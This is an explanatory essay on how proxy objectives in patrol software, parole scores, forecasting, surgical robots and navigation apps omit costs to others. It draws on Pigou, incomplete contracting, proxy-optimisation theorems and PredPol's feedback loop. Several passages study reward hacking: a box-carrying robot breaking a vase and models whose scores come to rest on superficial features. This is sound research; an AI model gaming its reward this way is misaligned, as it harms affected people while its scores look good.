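# Specifying objectives for policing, parole, forecasting and surgical robots: proxy targets that omit costs borne by others

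## Objectives, proxy targets and costs borne by others

Police departments, parole boards, forecasters, hospitals and drivers use or test software built around a measurable target. A patrol system ranks streets by the crime police are likely to record there. A parole score estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. Forecasting systems are designed to achieve a high prediction score, surgical robots to complete a procedure, and navigation apps to shorten a journey. These targets are sensible things to measure, but they leave out consequences for people who had no part in choosing them, such as a resident whom officers stop for no good reason, a prisoner refused parole who would not have reoffended, or a family on a quiet road that an app has turned into a shortcut.

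Economists, management scholars and computer scientists have all written about this gap, but their vocabularies only partly overlap. Five terms cover most of what a newcomer needs.

### Terms

An objective is the quantity that designers build a system to maximise or minimise. For a robot vacuum cleaner, this might be the area of floor covered on one battery charge. Very often the objective is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of what people want. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) borrow an example from the economics of pay, in which a garage rewards its mechanics for completed repairs. Repairs are easier to count than honest diagnoses, so the mechanics have a reason to mislead customers about what their cars need.

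Another weak point of predictive models is the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In an email filter, the label may be the user's click on "report spam". People also click that button to get rid of newsletters they once signed up for, so the filter learns to predict clicks, which are a close but imperfect measure of spam. A parole model has a similar problem when its label is rearrest, because an arrest depends on what the police did as well as what the released person did.

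The operator is the body that deploys a system and chooses its objective, such as a bank that screens loan applications by computer. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the word for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, but concede that these could be different bodies. They often are in public services, where a vendor may have chosen the label years before a county bought the product.

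An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the operator, without their agreement or any payment. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances or make the driver lose control. A buyer who hears of such a fault will pay less for the car, which gives the maker a reason to fix it. Pedestrians don't pay the maker, so harm to them costs the firm little unless a court or regulator steps in. Askell and colleagues expect firms to spend too little on preventing such harm.

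"Others" here means everyone except the operator, including the person the system scores. A prisoner is central to his own parole decision, but he counts as one of the others because he chooses neither the label nor the score at which the board refuses release. Korinek and Balwit similarly treat unfair discrimination against job and loan applicants as an externality.

### Whose goals the system serves

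Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment that writers on AI often conflate. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

They illustrate the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and wants it free of racial bias, so he removes the variable "race" from the training data. The program still picks up correlates of race (names, addresses, schools) from biased past decisions, and its recommendations are biased too. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model that maximises user engagement on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases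 political polarisation but carries on. This is a failure of social alignment because the model does what Mark wanted but harms everyone else.

Ted's rejected applicants are also "others" who are harmed. So the two categories sort failures by what the operator wanted, not by who was harmed.

Korinek and Balwit then retell the second story, except that Mark has not foreseen the polarisation and is dismayed by it. This version counts as a failure of direct alignment because he set a goal too narrow for his own purposes. The software's engagement objective and the damage are the same in both versions.

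A dismayed Mark and an indifferent Mark need different remedies. A dismayed Mark needs information and engineering. Korinek and Balwit break his task into working out the goal, conveying it to the machine, and getting the machine to act on it. Mark failed at the first step and Ted at the last. An indifferent Mark already has a system that does what he wants, so better engineering would only give him more of it. Pressure has to come from others, through social norms, prohibitions, minimum standards, rights that injured people can enforce in court, or taxes on the harmful activity. Korinek and Balwit propose assessing the system's impact first, as governments require environmental assessments for highways and pipelines, because an operator may not know about a harm and may have little reason to look for it.

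An outsider can't easily tell which Mark they are dealing with. The stories suggest a rough test, which is to show the operator the evidence of harm and see whether the objective changes.

Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) argue in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that AI safety work tends to describe harmful systems as accidents of design, which dismisses the possibility that the operator intended the objective. Their main example is Waze, Google's navigation app, which press reports accused of disregarding the effects of sending traffic down unsuitable streets. This is a position paper whose cases come from news stories and a lawsuit, so it can show that operators may omit costs to others deliberately or out of indifference, but not how often they do.

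It also shows a situation that fits neither Mark, in which the operator is willing but lacks the means. Overdorf and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Waze had no explicit way to hear from people who lived along its routes but did not use the app. Some of those residents worked around this by reporting road closures and heavy traffic on their streets so that the app would send drivers elsewhere. Fairness between groups does not settle the matter either, because an operator can adjust a patrol system until its errors fall evenly across a population and still never ask how the patrols affect the people subjected to them.

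The people affected by a system do not all want the same thing. Economists have known since Condorcet, and more generally since Kenneth Arrow's work around 1950, that no voting rule short of dictatorship will reliably turn many people's rankings into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a weaker standard, under which a system counts as socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings on which there is broad agreement. People may agree, for example, that option A beats both B and C while disagreeing about B against C. A person judging a target can use this standard. If two patrol plans prevented the same amount of crime, most people would prefer the one with fewer mistaken stops. But the standard cannot settle how many mistaken stops are worth accepting to prevent one burglary until some political process supplies an answer.

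### Pigou and the uncharged cost

The economic half of this goes back to the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou. Medema (2010), in *Pigou's “prima facie case”*, traces the analysis from Pigou's earlier book *Wealth and Welfare* to its fuller form in *The Economics of Welfare*. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, compares two ways of counting what an extra unit of investment yields. The private net product is what the investor gets. The social net product adds whatever lands on other people, good or bad:

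social net product = private net product + benefits to others − costs to others

Pigou's example of factory smoke can be illustrated with invented figures. One more load of coal earns the factory owner £100 but costs the surrounding households £130 in extra laundry, cleaning and lighting. The private net product is £100, and the social net product is £100 − £130 = −£30. The owner burns the coal because the £130 falls on others. An automated system whose objective counted only the owner's gain would burn it too, and would be better than the owner at finding more loads like it.

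Pigou's other cases include rabbits that overrun the land next to a game preserve and cars that wear out public roads. He also lists benefits that are hard to charge for, such as a lighthouse that guides ships which pay no toll. He concludes that the two parties to a deal cannot close this kind of gap by rewriting their contract, because the injured person is outside the deal, but that the state can, by taxing the activity or paying a bounty for it. He pointed to the British petrol duty and motor licence tax, which helped pay for road upkeep.

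Pigou argued that some losses to other people do not belong in the sum. When a cheaper method of production takes business from an older one, the old producers' loss is matched by their customers' gain from lower prices, so he called it a fallacy to count the loss as a social cost. Korinek and Balwit are less strict. They class the fall in wages that automation can cause as an externality that works through prices, and they allow that a society may want to act on it because of its effect on inequality. The two positions are compatible because Pigou was adding up a total, which does not show who gained and who lost.

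A surgical patient is a harder case than any of these. He is one of the "others", because the hospital operates the robot, but he is also the client and has consented to an operation for his own benefit. Read strictly, the definition of an externality does not cover his pain or slow recovery, since he agreed to the risk. In his rabbit example, Pigou made an exception for neighbours who are landlord and tenant, because the rent can then make up for the damage. Patient and hospital likewise have a relationship in which terms, price or liability could account for the cost. That works only if the patient knows what the designers built the robot to optimise, and Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of complex AI systems will usually be able to judge how safe those systems are. Someone who consents to the removal of his gallbladder has hardly consented to a measure of success that excludes everything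 after the last cut. It therefore seems right to treat his later pain as a cost that the target omits, whether or not it is called an externality.

### Kerr and the incomplete contract

Pigou's factory owner knows what he wants and gets it, but management research took up the case in which people who set a reward don't get what they wanted from it. The classic text is Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, first published in 1975 and updated as Kerr (1995). Kerr begins by observing that people and animals find out which activities earn a reward and then do those things, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else.

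Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that rewarding one thing while hoping for another is not always folly. Organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may do well to reward one while hoping for the other. One of their examples is a police department, whose working goals may call for practical activities like "social work". The argument has some force for human staff, since an officer can spend an hour calming a family dispute even if nobody counts it. It has much less force for an optimiser, which has no good sense apart from what it is rewarded for and so is likely to leave undone whatever its designers hoped for but did not reward.

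Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why designers leave things out by comparing a reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each of an AI system's actions in each situation, to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the payment for every action in every circumstance, and nobody writes one. They argue that reward functions will also be incomplete, and call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

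Some gaps in an objective exist because nobody thought of the case. Others exist because the designers decided that further work was not worth the money, or because no known technique could teach the machine the missing item. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose, planning to revise the reward once they know more. Gaps therefore do not divide neatly into oversights and choices. A team that skips a consideration to save a month's work has made a choice, though without wishing to harm anyone. If that consideration was a cost borne by others, the team has saved its own money at their expense.

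Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main illustration adapts an example from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on boxes moved. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward has no penalty for breaking it. A human mover whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks round it, because she may have to pay for the breakage or lose her job, and she would feel bad about it anyway. Courts, customs and conscience fill the gap in her contract. These outside rules also protect people who never signed anything, so they can reach cases that Pigou thought no private contract could. They conjecture, but do not test, that any robust solution for AI systems will have to draw on outside norms in a similar way.

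According to the economics of jobs with several parts, a strong reward for the part an employer can measure pulls effort away from the parts it can't. A weaker reward can then be better, as when a school pays teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to driving, where a car that must also make room for other road users may need a smaller reward for speed than its engineers could easily give it. Similarly, in patrols and parole, sharpening the measured target is not necessarily an improvement when the unmeasured costs are large.

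### The five systems in late 2026

The urgency of these problems depends partly on whether the systems are already in use. Parole scores, published forecasts and navigation apps are in ordinary use, but the picture in policing is more mixed. University of South Florida researchers began a pilot with the Sarasota police in February 2026, using a system that forecasts crime patterns to help place patrols in real time, according to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news article. The same article describes a wider shift in police use of AI from forecasting to investigative tools such as video search. Forecasting aimed at people continues, however. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carries a September 2026 report, based on a 404 Media investigation, that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who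 then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

In surgery the answer depends on who controls the instruments. In April 2025 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence approved 11 robotic systems for use in the country's hospital trusts, on condition that the manufacturers continue to collect data, BioWorld reported. Autonomous surgical robots are at a much earlier stage. One of them, SRT-H, had a 100% success rate on eight gallbladders outside a living body, according to the abstract quoted by MedicalBrief. Surgeons steered the humanoid robots throughout the preclinical trial described in UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* (July 2026).

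| System | What it optimises | Whose costs the target omits | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol direction | Fit between patrols and predicted recorded crime | Residents and passers-by whom officers stop or watch without cause | Real-time patrol planning in trial; forecasts about individual drivers in use, according to 404 Media |
| Parole scoring | Accuracy in predicting reoffending, often measured by rearrest | Prisoners who stay locked up but would not have reoffended, and their families | Deployed |
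| Forecasting | Prediction score | People harmed by an event that the forecast itself makes more likely | Deployed |
| Surgical robot | Successful completion of the procedure | The patient, for pain and recovery after the procedure ends | Surgeon-controlled robots deployed; autonomous robots in preclinical research |
| Navigation app | The user's travel time | Residents, pedestrians and other drivers along the route | Deployed |

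## Finding the cost that a target leaves out

Nobody publishes a list of the costs that a new target omits, so whoever sets or judges one has to work them out from how the system will operate. Four questions turn up most of them:

1. Does the label measure what it is named for?
2. What else does the decision change?
3. Does acting on the prediction alter the outcome or the later data?
4. Who pays when the operator's number improves?

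We can apply them to an invented system in which a city council sends its food inspectors to the restaurants that a model ranks as most likely to break hygiene rules. The objective is the number of violations found per day of inspection, and the label is a violation that an inspector recorded on an earlier visit.

### The four questions on one system

Council staff call the model's score "hygiene risk", but the model learned from inspectors' notes. A note exists only if an inspector turned up, noticed a fault and thought it worth recording. Strict inspectors write more notes than lenient ones, and a kitchen that undercooks chicken on Saturday nights can pass on a Tuesday morning. A reviewer can check a label by asking what event creates the record and which cases would leave no record.

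In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Neth (2026) distinguishes several ways a proxy can differ from what people want. It may measure something that is only correlated with the real goal, as recorded violations are with food poisoning. It may cover the right things but weigh them crudely, so that a cracked tile and a broken fridge each count as one violation. Or it may leave some things out. A reviewer can find a weak correlation or crude weights by examining the label closely. This helps less with omissions, because whatever is left out has no label to examine, so the reviewer has to start from the decision instead.

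When the council decides to inspect a kitchen, the kitchen closes for a morning, the cook loses half a day's pay, and the regulars eat somewhere else. The reviewer can list how the inspection affects each person, then cross off the gains and losses that the objective already counts. The remaining items are the omitted payoffs, meaning consequences of a decision that matter but are absent from the target. These include benefits too, such as customers not falling ill.

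In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) explain why designers miss items on this list. They borrow the software engineer Michael A. Jackson's distinction between a machine and the part of the world where people install it. The machine can sense and affect only some of that world, and a specification usually describes only that portion. For example, a home-rental platform such as Airbnb could accept guests of every background at equal rates and still disrupt the housing of neighbours who never use it.

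A prediction can change the probability of the event it predicts, which is called performative prediction. For example, a restaurant owner who hears that she is on the high-risk list may clean her kitchen before the inspector arrives. The inspector then finds no violations, which can make a useful forecast look like a bad one. Acting on predictions can also create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it next learns from. Inspectors find violations only in the kitchens they visit, so next year's data will contain many violations from streets the model already ranked as high-risk and few from anywhere else. Banks have a similar problem with loans, because they can't observe whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

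The two effects need separate checks. The reviewer checks for performative prediction by asking who will hear of the prediction and what they could do in response. To check for a feedback loop, she asks whether the label would exist if the decision had gone the other way.

Finally, suppose the council's number rises from two violations a day to three. The model may be finding dirtier kitchens, but inspectors could get the same rise by skipping outlying villages, where travel takes up much of the day, or by writing up trivial faults. Skipping the villages would harm the people who eat there, and writing up trivial faults would harm the owners. Neth gives a similar example from universities, in which a department that maximises its publication count floods journals with variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

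Neth compares what a target omits to parties with no representative in a negotiation over a fixed pot of resources. For externalities the comparison is almost literal, because the omitted costs fall on actual people who had no say.

### Why an omission grows under optimisation

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives reviewers a mathematical reason to be wary of accepting an omitted cost just because it is small today.

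In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but the target covers only J of them (J < L). Every attribute uses up some of a limited supply of resources, and each has a minimum value. The system gradually changes the world to raise the target as high as the resource limit allows.

If this process settles, every attribute outside the target ends at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly without affecting the target, then use the freed resources to increase something the target includes. The target would rise, so the process can't have finished.

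Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the target, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, true value rises at first, flattens out and then falls. The eventual fall occurs whichever two attributes the target contains. Setting each attribute to 5 gives a true value of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, maximizing revenue plus engagement quality raises those two to about 7.07 each and reduces the others to zero, which gives a true value of 14.1.

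So far, the damage depends on how low the floors are, and a floor may be quite tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions to show that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

- Take any level of true value, however low. The states that respect the resource limit and reach at least that level must form a compact set, which here means one that is closed and bounded. Put loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or makes things worse than the chosen level. This test ignores the floors.
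- At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor.

If the compactness condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete target will leave welfare at or below any chosen level, provided the floor is low enough for that level. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete target can be optimised along some path that avoids this guaranteed loss.

When compactness holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value added by a small increase in it, divided by the resources that the increase uses. Compactness follows if three conditions are met. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise, and must shrink towards zero, as the attribute grows. True value and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. The resources needed per unit of increase in any attribute must never fall close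 to zero.

The result does not depend on how the optimiser works, but it does depend on scarcity. Without a shared budget, the system would gain nothing by reducing what the target leaves out. The result also assumes that the target stays fixed and that the system optimises it as far as possible. The theorem therefore does not cover a council that rewrites its target every year, or one whose inspectors ignore half of the model's suggestions.

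### A worked example

Suppose the council has ten inspector-days a week. It spends x of them looking for violations and y helping kitchens prevent them, so x + y = 10. Both activities have diminishing returns, and the true value of the week's work is √x + √y. The target includes only √x, the value of looking for violations. The council starts at x = 2.

| Days hunting (x) | Days helping (y) | Target (√x) | True value (√x + √y) |
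|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The target improves in every row. True value rises until x = 5, returns to its starting level at x = 8, and then drops sharply. Moving the last day from helping to hunting raises the target by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84.

True value turns down after x = 5 because the sensitivities of the two activities change. At x = 2, a little more hunting is worth 0.35 per day and a little more helping only 0.18, so the target covers the activity the council needs more. At x = 5 the two are equal, and after that helping, which the target omits, is worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that a target covering the attributes with the highest sensitivity will raise true value near the starting point, as long as the system wastes nothing.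 A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence about what the same target will do at full strength.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar progression in AI models trained on a proxy reward. Early in training, a high reward goes with genuine quality, but later the models produce outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

The council's loss is bounded, unlike the loss in the theorem, because helping can't fall below zero days, where true value is still 3.16. A loss can be unlimited only if the omitted quantity can keep falling and the harm keeps growing as it does. Suppose that y could fall below zero, as goodwill can, and that true value were −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so that harm grows exponentially as either quantity falls. At x = y = 5, true value is about −0.01. With a floor of −5 on y, maximizing the target raises x to 15 and lowers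 true value to about −148. With a floor of −10, true value ends near −22,000. So a reviewer who finds a harm that the target omits should ask how bad it could get, as well as how big it is now.

### Neth's objections

Neth accepts the mathematics but doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail.

One objection is that the condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if a floor is low enough, and real floors may not be. In Neth's example, true value is x + y, the target is x, neither x nor y can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Optimising the target always ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, where true value is 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started at x = y = 3, where true value is 6, but a small gain for someone who started at x = y = 2, where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimising the target lowers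 true value.

The other objection is that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every measure of true value that has a lower limit. Proxies can fail even when there is such a limit. For example, the council's target did damage even though no split of the week could score below zero.

Neth proposes two other conditions.

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true value is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Full optimisation of the target then misses the best outcome.
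- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Full optimisation then eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

The council meets both Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Its best week includes five days of helping, and a week with no helping is worth at most 3.16, compared with 4.24 at the start. If the council had started by using only two of its ten days, one on each activity, the true value would have started at 2. Minimal Balance would still hold, but Actual Balance would fail, and even a crude target would have improved on the starting value.

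Actual Balance seems the more useful of the two in practice, because a reviewer can ask people who know the service whether any improvement in the number could make up for losing the omitted thing entirely. If they say no, the target is dangerous to optimise fully. Some machine-learning researchers also use a baseline of this kind. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable when optimising it gives a worse true result than a reference policy, which is a way of behaving used for comparison.

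Neth also defines two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the best achievable true value minus the true value at the target's optimum, which for the council is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. Actual proxy loss is the true value at the starting point minus the true value at the target's optimum, or 4.24 − 3.16 = 1.08. The council should measure and pursue true value if doing so would use up less than 1.31 in the same units. Neth's conditions, like the theorem, are about the long run, so none of this shows how quickly the harm arrives.

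Other recent work supports Neth on lower limits. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) keep all values between 0 and 1 and ask how many errors a target can contain before optimising it might lead to the worst outcome. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which the trains crash, at 0. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1, so it will crash the trains even though it is right about three quarters of the possible states.

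Cross and colleagues show that if people regard no state as perfect, a target that misjudges a single state can be catastrophic. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, so a target could judge 1,023 of them correctly, or about 99.9%, and still be catastrophic. The result shows that an error allowance can permit such a target, but it does not show that training would produce one. Even so, high average accuracy is poor reassurance once a system searches for the highest score.

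In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also limit how good or bad an outcome can be. They give conditions under which a very capable system with a fixed, outcome-based objective does worse than one acting at random. Under the same conditions, holding the system's capability to the right level produces valuable results, much as the council did best by stopping at x = 5.

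### When a narrower target is safe

Every workable target leaves something out, so a designer needs to know which omissions are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) offer a strict test in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a target hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in the opposite order from their true value.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A target that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe by this test, because a plan that scores higher on it is never worse for the owner. A target that counts only the attic fails the test because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

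Cruder weights can also be harmless. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a target that counts each as 1 never reverses the owner's ranking. But if the kitchen were worth 3 instead of 2, the target would wrongly rank the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that omissions are acceptable if together they matter less than any single thing the target includes. This is a little too lenient. Suppose the target includes rooms worth 1 and 1.5 and omits one worth 0.9. The rule allows this omission, but the target scores the 1.5 room alone above the other two together, which are worth 1.9. It is safer to compare the omissions with the smallest difference in score between any two options. If the omissions can never total more than that difference, the target cannot reverse a ranking.

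Few real targets will pass. If a system can choose among all possible policies, including those that pick actions at random, the only targets that pass are those that rank every policy exactly as true value does and those that give every policy the same score. But if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always some target that differs from true value and is still safe and informative. A simplified score is therefore much more likely to be safe when a police chief uses it to choose among four fixed rosters than when software uses it to set every car's route minute by minute.

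Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a target as hackable if the target gives a low score to some excellent behaviour, even when the robot is very unlikely to find that behaviour. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable target also does not always lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the true result is poor. They cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

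### Measuring the gap

Neth's ideal proxy loss has a close relative in Kulynych and colleagues' definition of an externality, which goes back to Pigou. They imagine a well-meaning operator who wants both a good result for itself and a good result for society, but who has to work from its own description of social benefit. They then compare two systems. One is the system the operator builds from that description, and the other is the system it would have built from the true benefit function, with everyone's interests correctly entered. The externality is the difference in true social benefit between them:

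externality = true benefit of the system built − true benefit of the system built with the true benefit function

A negative result means harm. If the council has no interests of its own in the matter, its externality is 3.16 − 4.47 = −1.31, the same size as its ideal proxy loss. In everyday use, an externality is a cost to someone else. Here it measures how much better things could have been, not who bears the loss, so a reviewer still needs to ask who does.

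Kulynych and colleagues also estimate that the gap grows roughly with the square of the error in the operator's description of social benefit. The council's figures show a similar pattern in the split of days. Missing the best split by one day (x = 6) leaves a gap of 0.023, and missing it by two days leaves a gap of 0.094, about four times as much. Small errors therefore do little harm when an operator has to rely on estimates.

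The result is a local approximation. It assumes that benefits are smooth with diminishing returns and that the system is already close to the best one for the operator's description. If the square rule held throughout, the loss from missing the best split by five days, at x = 10, would be 25 times the loss from missing it by one. It is actually about 58 times as large. Leaving an affected group out of the objective altogether is the kind of large error for which the rule is least reliable.

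Even a complete benefit function does not prevent harm if the goal itself is harmful. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a facial recognition system for surveillance can be entirely fair with respect to skin colour and still reduce the whole population's privacy. Similarly, a program that allocates unsafe housing efficiently and fairly still places every tenant in unsafe housing.

Their formula can miss these harms. If the operator's description of benefit is already correct, the two systems it compares are the same and the gap is zero. The harm shows up only when the system is compared with having no such system, or with repairing the houses first, so those options belong in the review from the start.

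## Choosing what a patrol system predicts

The best-known patrol software came from PredPol. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles adapted it from a method for forecasting earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011, according to The Markup (2021). The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. Researchers still use PredPol's method as their main test case, partly because the company was one of the few vendors to publish its method.

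### From crime records to patrol boxes

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that the Los Angeles police tried. The software divided the map into squares 150 metres across, about the size of a city block, and estimated how many crimes a day to expect in each one:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, which is high if police recorded many crimes there over the past 365 days. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the square, which happened at time tᵢ. Each boost starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω, where θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off. The model includes these boosts because burglars tend to return to places they have burgled.

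In an invented example, a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes per day, or one every 50 days, with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. A burglary this morning adds 0.02, doubling the expected rate to 0.04. A week later, half the boost has gone and the rate has fallen to about 0.03.

At four every morning the software recalculated these figures, ranked the squares and put the top 20 in each police division on a map. Officers got a printed copy at roll call and went to those squares when they had time to spare. The formula uses the place, time and type of recorded crimes, so its results depend heavily on which records a department feeds into it. It has no term for who lives in a square or whether a patrol there would prevent any crime.

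### Arrests, discoveries and reports

A police department can train a patrol system on arrests, crimes that officers discover on patrol, or crimes that victims and witnesses report.

Arrest records miss the burglar who got away, and they depend on where officers were and whom they chose to arrest. Discovered crimes are a little broader, since an officer can log an offence without arresting anyone, but officers discover none on streets where they aren't present and very few behind closed doors. With either label, the record would probably not exist if the patrol had gone somewhere else, which is a warning sign of a feedback loop.

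Victims' reports look much better on this point, because people can phone the police from streets that no officer has visited. Vendors have used this argument to defend their systems. PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and Azavea, which made the rival product HunchLab, said its crime data came from victims, according to Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021). Victims and witnesses account for around 80% of crime reports and officers at the scene for about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

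But victims do not report many crimes to the police. Akpinar and colleagues cite a 2018 US survey in which victims had reported 63% of robberies, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Older people and women report more often than others. Reporting rates are not always lower in Black or poor neighbourhoods. In one study that Akpinar and colleagues review, assaults in which both people were Black had the highest reporting rate, 44%, against 25–33% for other pairings.

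The police also have to accept a report before it is recorded. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* gives an example from Kensington. Middle-class residents there tended to report crimes and have their reports accepted. Police tended to reject reports from White working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes at all.

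Reports can rise while crime stays the same. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates crime policy in Bolivia. In its model, a victim's chance of reporting a crime depends on trust in institutions, so the model counts crimes and reports separately. If trust grows in a neighbourhood and more victims report crimes, a patrol system that counts only reports could send more patrols there, as if crime had risen.

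### How patrols feed the next forecast

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to work out what happens when a model learns from discovered crime. One officer covers two districts. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in the first district and a black ball for each one in the second. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour, so a district's share of recorded crime determines its chance of being patrolled. If she discovers a crime, she adds a ball of the same colour.

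Suppose she has a 0.12 chance of discovering a crime on a visit to the first district and a 0.10 chance in the second. Ensign and colleagues set the goal of patrolling each district in proportion to its crime, which would give the first district 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.10) = 54.5% of patrols. If x is the share it gets now, its share of new discoveries will on average be

0.12x / (0.12x + 0.10(1 − x))

With an even split (x = 0.5) this comes to 54.5%, which is the right answer. But a department that then moves 54.5% of its patrols to the first district will make 59.0% of its discoveries there, because officers now go there more often as well as finding more on each visit. If it retrains on those discoveries, it overshoots. The first district's share of discoveries exceeds its share of patrols by

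x(1 − x)(0.12 − 0.10) / (0.12x + 0.10(1 − x))

This is positive for every split except x = 0 and x = 1, so the share drifts upwards until the first district has all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that the same happens for any two unequal rates, even 10% and 11%.

Equal crime rates are no safer, because the excess is zero at every split and nothing pulls the patrols towards 50%. The long-run share is random, but its distribution depends on the balls in the urn at the start. A department that begins with 60 red balls and 40 black ones will probably settle somewhere near 60%, even though the districts have the same amount of crime.

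The speed of the drift, which the proof doesn't give, depends heavily on how long the system keeps old records. If each round of training uses only the latest discoveries, the ratio of patrols between the two districts grows by a factor of 1.2 each time, and one district's share rises from 50% to 86% after ten rounds. If the system keeps everything and starts with 100 records from each district, that share reaches 70% on the average path only after about 23,000 records. PredPol's one-year window falls between these extremes. But PredPol picked the 20 highest-ranked squares instead of splitting patrols in proportion, so a small lead in the records could decide whether a square was picked at all.

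Most departments record both the crimes officers discover and the crimes reported to them. Reports come in from both districts every day, wherever the officer is, and Ensign and colleagues assume that these reports match the true crime rates. If x is the first district's share of patrols and each kind of record has a weight of 0.5, an average day adds 0.06x + 0.06 to the first district's total and 0.05(1 − x) + 0.05 to the second's. The patrol split settles where the first district's share of these additions equals x, which is at 56.8% for these weights and elsewhere for others.

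| Weight on discovered crime | Long-run share of patrols in the first district |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% |
| 0.11 | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 56.8% |
| 0.9 | 71.3% |
| 1 | 100% |

With a weight of 0.11, discoveries make up about 6% of all records, matching the share of reports from officers at the scene. The loop then has little effect, which is a strong reason to use victims' reports, as long as people in both districts are equally likely to report.

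### Correcting for where officers went

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some discoveries, discarding more from the district that officers visit more. With two districts, the chance of keeping a discovery from one equals the share of patrols that went to the other.

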